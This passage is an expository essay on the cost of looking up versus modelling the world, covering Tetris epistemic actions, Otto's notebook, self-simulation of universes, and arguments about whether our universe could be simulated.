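People can also change the world to make it easier to read. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied Tetris, a video game where players turn and shift falling shapes to fit them together. They found that players turned pieces more often than necessary. Turning a piece by 90 degrees on the screen can take as little as 100 milliseconds, plus perhaps 200 to choose the button. From a pilot study of three players, Kirsh and Maglio estimated that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. They called such turns *epistemic actions*, meaning physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking easier.

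In about 1 per cent of drops, players first moved the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns. They were more likely to do this when a piece had far to fall and was harder to line up by eye. Intermediate players dropped pieces from an average height of about 13 squares, but from about 19 after checking against the wall.

Kirsh and Maglio argued that even experts rely on epistemic actions, and later claimed that players use them more as they improve. But *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray, 2011), which examined 173 Tetris games by 59 players, from beginners to extreme experts, found that extra turns became more common as beginners improved but almost disappeared among experts. In a game of more than a million points, the best player turned only one of 1,281 pieces further than any placement could require, and five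 both clockwise and anticlockwise. Even these may not have been epistemic actions, because a player who changes their mind about where to put a piece makes the same moves.

Destefano and colleagues studied far more players over a wider range of skill, so their result is more reliable. They suggest that people use whichever source of information takes less effort, and that practice makes mental work easier. The block-copying results also fit this explanation, since people looked less often when looking took more effort.

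### Address, bandwidth and delay

Suppose the world has $N$ locations and each contains $b$ bits. A full copy takes $Nb$ bits. A reasoner that looks things up instead needs only an address, which takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and room for what it finds there:

$$\log_2 N + b$$

It also needs a channel that carries $C$ bits per second, and every look involves a delay $\tau$ before the data start to arrive. Looking at $k$ locations one after another takes

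$$k\left(\tau + \frac{b}{C}\right)$$

For example, a clerk might have a camera that can point at any of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) shelves in a warehouse, each with a 1,000-bit label. Storing a copy of all the labels would take about a billion bits, but to look up one label with the camera, the clerk needs to store only 20 bits for the shelf number and 1,000 for the label. If the camera takes 0.4 seconds to turn and sends 10,000 bits per second, reading one label takes half a second.

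This works well if the clerk knows the shelf number. If she is looking for a particular lamp and the goods are in no order, she has to read half the labels on average, which takes about three days. If they are in alphabetical order, she can start in the middle and halve the range with each look, so she needs about 20 looks, or 10 seconds. An orderly world therefore lets her store less about where things are.

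A question about the whole warehouse, such as whether the number of empty shelves is even, is much harder to answer, because reading every label takes six days. If the contents of each shelf change at random about once a day, five-sixths of her readings will be out of date by the time she finishes. Even if she had room to write them all down, her record would probably not match the warehouse at any one moment.

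The counting argument still applies to the clerk. Over six days a billion bits pass through her memory, but if she has room for only one label, each new one replaces the last. Her own state never determines the state of the warehouse. She can still answer any question about a single shelf because the warehouse stores the labels. The people in Lewis Carroll's story similarly use the country as its own map.

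Addresses remain short even for a world the size of the observable universe. The main difficulties in looking something up at that scale are needing a channel to it and waiting for the answer, which can take billions of years.

### What nobody can look up

Nobody can observe next year's eclipse yet. An almanac lists it only because an astronomer calculated it from a model, so anyone who uses the almanac relies on someone else's stored model. Brooks's robots could do without most predictions because they checked their surroundings often and could react in time. But a driver on an icy road has to brake before the bend, because it is too late to react once the car begins to slide.

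Information from distant things arrives late. We see the Sun as it was eight minutes ago, and the demon that wanted to predict the next hour could not see everything it needed until the hour was over. Other facts are hidden, such as the contents of a locked safe or a past event that left no trace. Some observations also change the thing being observed, as measurements of a quantum state usually do.

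We also cannot observe what might have happened. A Tetris player can find out how a piece would fit by turning it, and can turn it back with little effort. But an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge would have held a heavier lorry cannot safely find out by driving one across, so she needs a model of the bridge.

David Kirsh, who later studied the Tetris players, used cases of this kind against Brooks in 1991. He agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that concepts are necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control, and make others much easier. A creature that has to predict other agents, or prepare for dangers it cannot yet sense, can't rely on its present surroundings alone. Brooks's allowance for partial models answers part of this objection. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, from Brooks's laboratory, could return to places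 out of sight, but it did so using a stored map of landmarks, so it doesn't show that a robot can do without storage.

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described two kinds of "representation-hungry" problems. One kind involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as planning next year's holiday. The other involves things that are present but share no simple physical feature. For example, a person cannot sort the stolen goods in a room from the rest by shape or colour. Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin replied in 2014 that such problems cannot settle whether thinking requires representations, because the answer depends on what explains simpler behaviour.

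The capacity a person needs does not depend on whether we call her internal states representations. If her actions today depend on which of eight places she hid a key in yesterday, and nothing around her now indicates the place, then her own state must be different in each of the eight cases. That takes at least 3 bits of her capacity.

### Otto's notebook

She could also write the hiding place in a notebook. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They count the notebook as part of his mind because it plays the same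 role for him as memory does for her.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool can affect thinking without being part of it. They also argue that human memory has characteristic patterns that a notebook lacks, such as remembering the first and last items in a list best. Defenders reply that what matters is how Otto uses the information. Another worry is that if the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind, so might every library and website he could consult. Clark and Chalmers limit this by requiring that Otto always has the notebook with him, can use it easily and trusts it automatically. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted each entry in the past.

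This dispute matters for capacity only because it changes where we draw the line between part and rest. Suppose Otto has $n$ bits, the rest of the world has $m$, and the notebook takes $k$ of those $m$ bits. If the notebook is part of Otto, he has $n + k$ bits and the rest has $m - k$. The limit on the fraction of worlds that any rule can describe correctly then rises from $2^{-m}$ to

$$2^{-(m-k)}$$

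A notebook of 200 pages with 2,000 characters on each holds about 3.2 million bits, which is negligible compared with the entropy of even a litre of air. Counting the notebook as part of its owner doesn't let him read it any faster.

We could keep extending Otto to include libraries, computers and anything else he can consult. Each addition moves bits from the rest of the world to the part, and the counting argument applies again to the larger part. The limit disappears only when Otto is the whole world, and he would then describe it only in the sense that a row of switches records its own settings.

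## Whether a universe can be simulated from inside itself

A reasoner can look up facts about the present or the past, but to learn the future state of its whole universe, it would have to compute that state. Because the computer is part of the universe, it would have to compute its own future state too. This is called *self-simulation*.

### Universes inside a finite universe

In a finite universe, a computer with fewer states than the whole cannot hold a different record for each state of the whole. It can still simulate a smaller universe exactly, and a computer inside that one can simulate a smaller one again. If the original has a capacity of $C$ bits and each universe gives a fraction $f$ of its capacity to the next, the universe $k$ levels down has a capacity of

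$$f^k C$$

Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe, excluding gravity, is $10^{90}$ bits. If $f$ is one thousandth, the simulated universe ten levels down has $10^{60}$ bits, and the one thirty levels down has a single bit. Raising $f$ to one half extends the series to 298 levels. The series ends in either case, as Royce's maps do when drawn on real ground, and none of the smaller universes is a full copy of the original.

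Enthusiasts have built such universes in Conway's Game of Life. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A *unit cell* is a large pattern that behaves like a single cell of a simulated grid. In 1996, David Bell built the first one that simulates Life itself, according to LifeWiki's *Unit Cell*. Brice Due's later design, described in *OTCA metapixel*, is 2,048 cells wide and takes 35,328 steps to advance its simulated cell by one step. Here $f$ is about one in 4.2 million, and each update of a simulated cell takes about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ updates of real cells. In an example by Ghassaei (2020), simulating eight steps of a 15-by-15 grid takes 282,624 steps on a real grid about 30,800 cells wide.

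The reductions in size and speed multiply from level to level. A real grid $10^{12}$ cells wide can hold a simulated grid 488 million cells wide. That grid can hold one about 238,000 cells wide, which can hold one 116 cells wide, and the series stops there. If the real grid runs at a million steps per second, the first simulated grid advances 28 steps per second, the second one step every 21 minutes, and the third one step every 1.4 years. The exact reductions depend on the design. The unit cell described in LifeWiki's *p1 megacell* can simulate a much wider range of rules, but needs about 120,000 times as many cell updates.

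An infinite grid has room for infinitely many unit cells, so the number of levels has no limit. *Life Universe* (2023) presents an infinitely nested version, in which every cell is a unit cell made of smaller cells. Each level is still 35,328 times slower than the one it runs on.

### Wolpert's self-simulation lemma

Wolpert (2024) proves in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* that a universe can simulate itself exactly if it contains a computer whose memory can grow without limit. He divides the universe into an environment with a finite set of states $W$ and a computer with a set of states $N$. The computer's memory is finite at any moment, but the computer can always add more, so $N$ is infinite. Time advances in steps, and the laws are deterministic. If the environment starts in state $w_0$ and the computer in state $n_0$, the function $g(t, w_0, n_0)$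 gives the state of both after $t$ steps.

Wolpert assumes that $g$ is computable, so some program can work out the universe's state at any time from its initial state. He also assumes that the universe can run any program. More exactly, if the computer starts with a program in its memory and the program's data are in the environment, the computer will read in the data, run the program and stop with the right output.

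Such a universe can simulate any *other* universe with computable laws, because some program computes those laws and the computer can run it. Self-simulation is harder because the initial state includes the program. To write the program, a programmer has to know the computer's initial state, which depends on the program she writes.

Wolpert solves this with Kleene's recursion theorem, the result from computer science that lets a program use its own text. Take any computable rule that produces an output from a piece of data $w$ and a program $n$. The theorem guarantees that there is a program $n^*$ which, when given $w$, produces the output the rule assigns to $w$ and $n^*$ itself. The proof then takes four steps:

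1. Choose a time $\Delta t$. By the first assumption, $g(\Delta t, w, n)$ is a computable rule for producing an output from $w$ and $n$.
2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program $n^*$ whose output on any $w_0$ is $g(\Delta t, w_0, n^*)$.
3. Load $n^*$ into the computer. By the second assumption, the computer will eventually stop with that output.
4. The output is the state, at time $\Delta t$, of a universe whose environment started in $w_0$ and whose computer started with $n^*$. That is the universe the computer is in.

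The same program works for every initial state of the environment. A different $\Delta t$ generally requires a different program, but there is a procedure for constructing it.

One of Wolpert's examples makes the result less mysterious. The computer reads in $w_0$, does nothing but count the steps until $\Delta t$, and then calculates what has happened to the environment by then. It can easily add a description of itself at $\Delta t$, because its memory then held only $w_0$ and the count. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating. A worse form is to wait until $\Delta t$ and observe the environment's state directly, which he excludes by requiring that the computer have no contact with the environment after an early stage. He also describes a computer that never idles. It calculates the universe's state at one time, then the universe's state at the time that calculation finished, and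 so on, so it is always behind, like the machine in Popper's argument.

### Why the regress ends and the answer comes late

A computer that simulates its own universe step by step also simulates itself, and the simulated computer runs a simulation containing another computer. Suppose each simulated step takes 1,000 real steps. The computer then needs a billion steps to simulate the universe's first million. In those million steps, the simulated computer completes 1,000 steps of its own simulation, and the computer inside that simulation completes one. The next computer has not completed any. Such a simulation contains only a few copies of the computer at any time, and their number grows slowly as the simulation continues, whereas Wolpert writes of an infinite regress.

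Wolpert also proves that the output always appears later than the moment it describes. Suppose the computer had finished by $\Delta t$. It stops when it finishes, so its memory at $\Delta t$, written $n_{\Delta t}$, would be the output itself. The output encodes the state of the environment and the state of the memory in one string, so

$$n_{\Delta t} = \langle w_{\Delta t}, n_{\Delta t} \rangle$$

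where the brackets stand for the encoding. But the string on the right has to spell out everything in $n_{\Delta t}$ and also the state of the environment, so it is longer than $n_{\Delta t}$. The two cannot be equal. A self-simulating computer is therefore never a prophet of the whole universe, and Laplace's demon could not use one to foresee everything. The delay also keeps the result consistent with Wolpert's demon theorems, because the computer never has to report on the answer it is currently giving.

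The delay depends on requiring the output to describe the computer's own memory. The switches that copied other switches served as their own records. If a computer's memory may likewise serve as its own record, the computer has to write out only the state of the environment. The proof does not rule out finishing that part early if there is a shortcut for computing the environment's behaviour.

### A computer that outgrows its surroundings

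The lemma is consistent with the counting argument because the computer can become larger than the rest of the universe. Suppose the environment has $m$ bits and the laws never turn two different states into the same one. With a fixed program, the $2^m$ possible initial environments lead to $2^m$ different states of the universe at $\Delta t$. The computer must give a different output for each, so it needs at least $m$ bits by the time it finishes. Wolpert's computer can always reach this size, because its memory can grow while the environment's size is fixed. Emmy's memory, by contrast, is limited, and her environment is far larger than she is.

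In Wolpert's model, the new memory is not part of the environment, so the computer does not have to describe it before using it. A laptop in our universe would have to build new memory from existing matter, and a full description of the universe would have to include that matter's state. Setting the memory to a known state beforehand would only move the information elsewhere. The holographic bound also limits how much memory can fit in a fixed region, so the computer would have to keep spreading as its memory grew.

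Wolpert proves that self-reference alone does not make self-simulation impossible, but he does not claim that our universe satisfies his assumptions. He sketches how an isolated region of it might satisfy them, if the region had infinitely many usable degrees of freedom and followed deterministic laws at some coarse level of detail. He allows that cosmology may rule out a computer that can run every program, and he leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem makes self-simulation impossible at the quantum level.

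Critics of the *simulation hypothesis*, the idea that our world is a computer simulation, have argued that each simulated universe must be computationally weaker than the one that runs it, so the series of simulations must end. Wolpert replies that his lemma refutes this premise. The lemma does refute it for universes with unlimited memory, but the limit of $f^k$ still applies in a finite universe. Wolpert also holds that if we were simulating ourselves, asking which version was really us would be meaningless. This is plausible for the period that both versions share. But because of the delay, the original passes $\Delta t$ before the simulation reaches it, so someone who remembers an event after $\Delta t$ is not in that simulation.

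### What a simulation would cost

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza asks what our own physics would allow. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, uses Bekenstein's bound as the amount of information a simulation has to hold, and Landauer's limit as the energy each bit costs. Erasing a bit at temperature $\theta$ takes at least $k\theta \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. For an object of radius $R$ and total energy $E$, the energy needed to erase that many bits, $E_I$, is therefore related to the object's own energy by

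$$\frac{E_I}{E} = \frac{2\pi k\theta R}{\hbar c}$$

Vazza assumes that the computer is as cold as the radiation left over from the early universe, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Even then, the ratio is greater than 1 for anything with a radius of more than about 0.14 mm. For the Earth it is 47 billion. He considers three targets:

| Target | Finest detail | Bits | Energy in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
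| Visible universe | Planck length | $3.5 \times 10^{124}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{101}$ |
| Earth, full resolution | Planck length | $9.8 \times 10^{74}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{52}$ |
| Earth, low resolution | $1.2 \times 10^{-23}$ m | $1.65 \times 10^{51}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{28}$ |

The first target would take more than $10^{30}$ times the energy in the visible universe, which is about $2.7 \times 10^{71}$ joules. Simulating the Earth at full resolution would take about half the energy released by converting all the mass of the star cluster Palomar 2 into energy. Vazza expects every step of the simulation to take a similar amount of energy again.

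Vazza bases the resolution of the low-resolution Earth on observations of neutrinos from distant galaxies, which pass through the planet. The most energetic one detected so far had an energy of about $10^{17}$ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of $1.2 \times 10^{-23}$ metres. Vazza argues that a coarser simulation would conflict with such observations. He scales down the number of bits by the ratio of the Planck length squared to this wavelength squared. The energy required is then only what the Sun gives off in about two minutes, and a black hole with a radius of 1.3 nanometres could store the data.

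The remaining problem is that the simulation would be slow. To follow the neutrinos, it has to advance in steps of $4.1 \times 10^{-32}$ seconds, or about $2.4 \times 10^{31}$ steps per simulated second. Vazza calculates that the black hole could perform between $8 \times 10^{15}$ and $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations per bit per second, depending on its temperature. The black hole would therefore need between about 1.3 million and 95 million years to simulate one second on Earth. Using many processors would not help because, as Lloyd showed, they would have to share the same energy. Vazza also tries steps of $10^{-20}$ seconds, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured, and finds that the simulation would still run slower than real time.

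Vazza's storage argument for the whole universe is decisive if the simulation must represent every possible state down to the Planck length. His figures for the Earth support his conclusion less well, because Bekenstein's bound gives only the maximum information the Earth could contain. The Earth has about $10^{50}$ atoms, so his figure for full resolution allows nearly $10^{25}$ bits per atom, whereas a litre of air has an entropy of only about 30 bits per molecule. Vazza accepts that describing a system's behaviour may take less information than the maximum, and has himself estimated that less than about $10^{18}$ bits can describe the large-scale pattern of galaxies statistically. But he thinks it implausible that an error-free simulation of everything could need several orders of magnitude less.

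The energy figures assume that the computer erases bits. Reversible computation avoids much of this energy use in principle, though Vazza points out that correcting errors requires erasure. Slowness also doesn't make a simulation impossible. A pattern in the third simulated grid of the Game of Life goes through the same states whether a step takes a microsecond or 1.4 years, so nothing inside it could reveal the delay. The black hole's slowness does matter to a simulator who wants results, or to a predictor who needs them before the event.

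### Simulators with different physics

Vazza's limits apply only to a simulating universe with physics like ours. He tests this by randomly varying constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity over 40 orders of magnitude in a million imaginary universes. In some of them, with constants enormously different from ours, a computer could simulate the low-resolution Earth in real time on a modest power supply. He accepts that we could say nothing about a simulating universe with entirely different laws. Similarly, a conscious character in the video game Pac-Man could not work out that gravity or a third dimension exists.

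The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 paper started the modern debate, also suggests in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that the physics of the "basement universe", the one that no computer is simulating, might allow far more powerful computers than ours does. This is a good reply to claimed proofs that we are not in a simulation, but it does not show that a universe can be simulated from inside, because the simulator would be outside ours. The same question would arise about the simulator's own universe.

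### Simulating only what somebody observes

Bostrom's main objection is that Vazza considered the wrong kind of simulation, because a simulation needs only enough detail to seem real to the people in it. It can leave out the interior of the Earth, show distant stars as points of light, and fill in the microscopic world when somebody looks through a microscope. Many video games create their landscapes as the player reaches them. The program that displays the endlessly nested Game of Life must do something similar, because no computer can store every cell of an endless grid.

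Edge and Brown (2026), in *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, also argue that Vazza refuted a proposal Bostrom never made. They make the case more fully in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. In their view, the simulation has to produce people's experiences and keep them consistent with one another, but doesn't have to compute a planet. Vazza had already argued that keeping many people's experiences consistent soon becomes as demanding as simulating the planet, once some of them do physics experiments. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this without showing it. Vazza (2026) stood by his view on social media.

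Simulism cites an estimate that a person uses only about 10 bits per second of the trillion or so that the senses take in. Even storing the whole trillion, for eight billion people over a hundred years, would take about $2.5 \times 10^{31}$ bits. Two or three of Lloyd's one-kilogram computers could hold that, and it is more than $10^{19}$ times smaller than Vazza's lowest figure. The simulator would also have to work out what everyone will experience next and run whatever produces their thoughts. But the storage estimate shows that simulating experience could take vastly fewer resources than simulating the Earth at the resolution of a neutrino.

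Leaving out unobserved detail reduces the computation less when that detail has visible effects. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that a simulator cannot just invent microscopic events when people build devices that depend on them and check the results. For example, nobody watches the individual transistors in a computer chip, but a simulator that ignored them would still have to get every answer right. It would also have to store what it had already shown. If a geologist drills into a mountain and finds granite, the next geologist has to find granite in the same place. The storage needed therefore grows with the number of observations and the connections among them rather than with the size of the world, but it could still become large. Vazza may be right that physics experiments increase the resources a simulation needs, but he has not shown that they increase them to the level of his estimates.

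Bostrom thinks a simulator could also limit the computing power that nested simulations use by interfering with, or ending, any simulated civilisation that began to use too much. Most civilisations would then never run simulations of their own, unless the basement universe allowed infinite computation.

Simulation on demand does not make self-simulation possible, however, because a computer that simulates its own universe has to match what already exists. If it puts granite inside a mountain that is really limestone, its description is false, even if nobody ever drills there. A simulator who wants to convince the people in a simulated world can invent whatever they have not seen, because there is no independent fact to get wrong.

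### Whether undecidability rules simulation out

All these estimates assume that a large enough computer could carry out the simulation. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer could, whatever its size. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A complete theory of physics, including quantum gravity, would be a consistent formal system with a finite list of axioms, able to express arithmetic.
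2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, such a system contains true statements that it cannot prove. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, it cannot define truth for its own statements.
3. These unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. The full theory of the universe therefore needs something that no algorithm provides, which Faizal and colleagues call an external truth predicate.
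5. Any simulation is an algorithm, so it leaves part of the universe out.

They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses what a system can prove with what it can do. In the Game of Life, no general method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a computer can always find the next state of a finite pattern by counting each cell's neighbours, without knowing whether the pattern will settle down. The grid can therefore keep running even though undecidability limits what an observer can establish about its whole future.

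Redden argues convincingly that the existence of unprovable truths does not mean every simulation must fail. The third step, which Redden does not dispute, is weak too. Gödel's theorem does not establish that the microscopic state of a black hole is among the unprovable truths, and Faizal and colleagues do not derive this. They point to real undecidability results in physics, such as the proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a quantum material has an energy gap. But that result concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, and it does not show that the evolution of a finite piece of material from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem.

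They also rely on Chaitin's theorem, which they take to mean that a system cannot decide any statement above a certain complexity. This is too strong, because the theorem applies only to proofs that particular strings have high complexity. If $r$ is a billion random digits, the statement "$r = r$" is about as complex as $r$ but trivial to prove.

Redden accepts that simulation would fail if nature did something no Turing machine can do, such as solving an undecidable problem to reach its next state. Nobody has found a physical process that does this. Wolpert excludes the possibility in his lemma by assuming that the universe's evolution is computable. He also assumes deterministic laws. If quantum results are genuinely random, a computer could calculate their probabilities and produce a typical history, but it could not reliably produce the one that happens.
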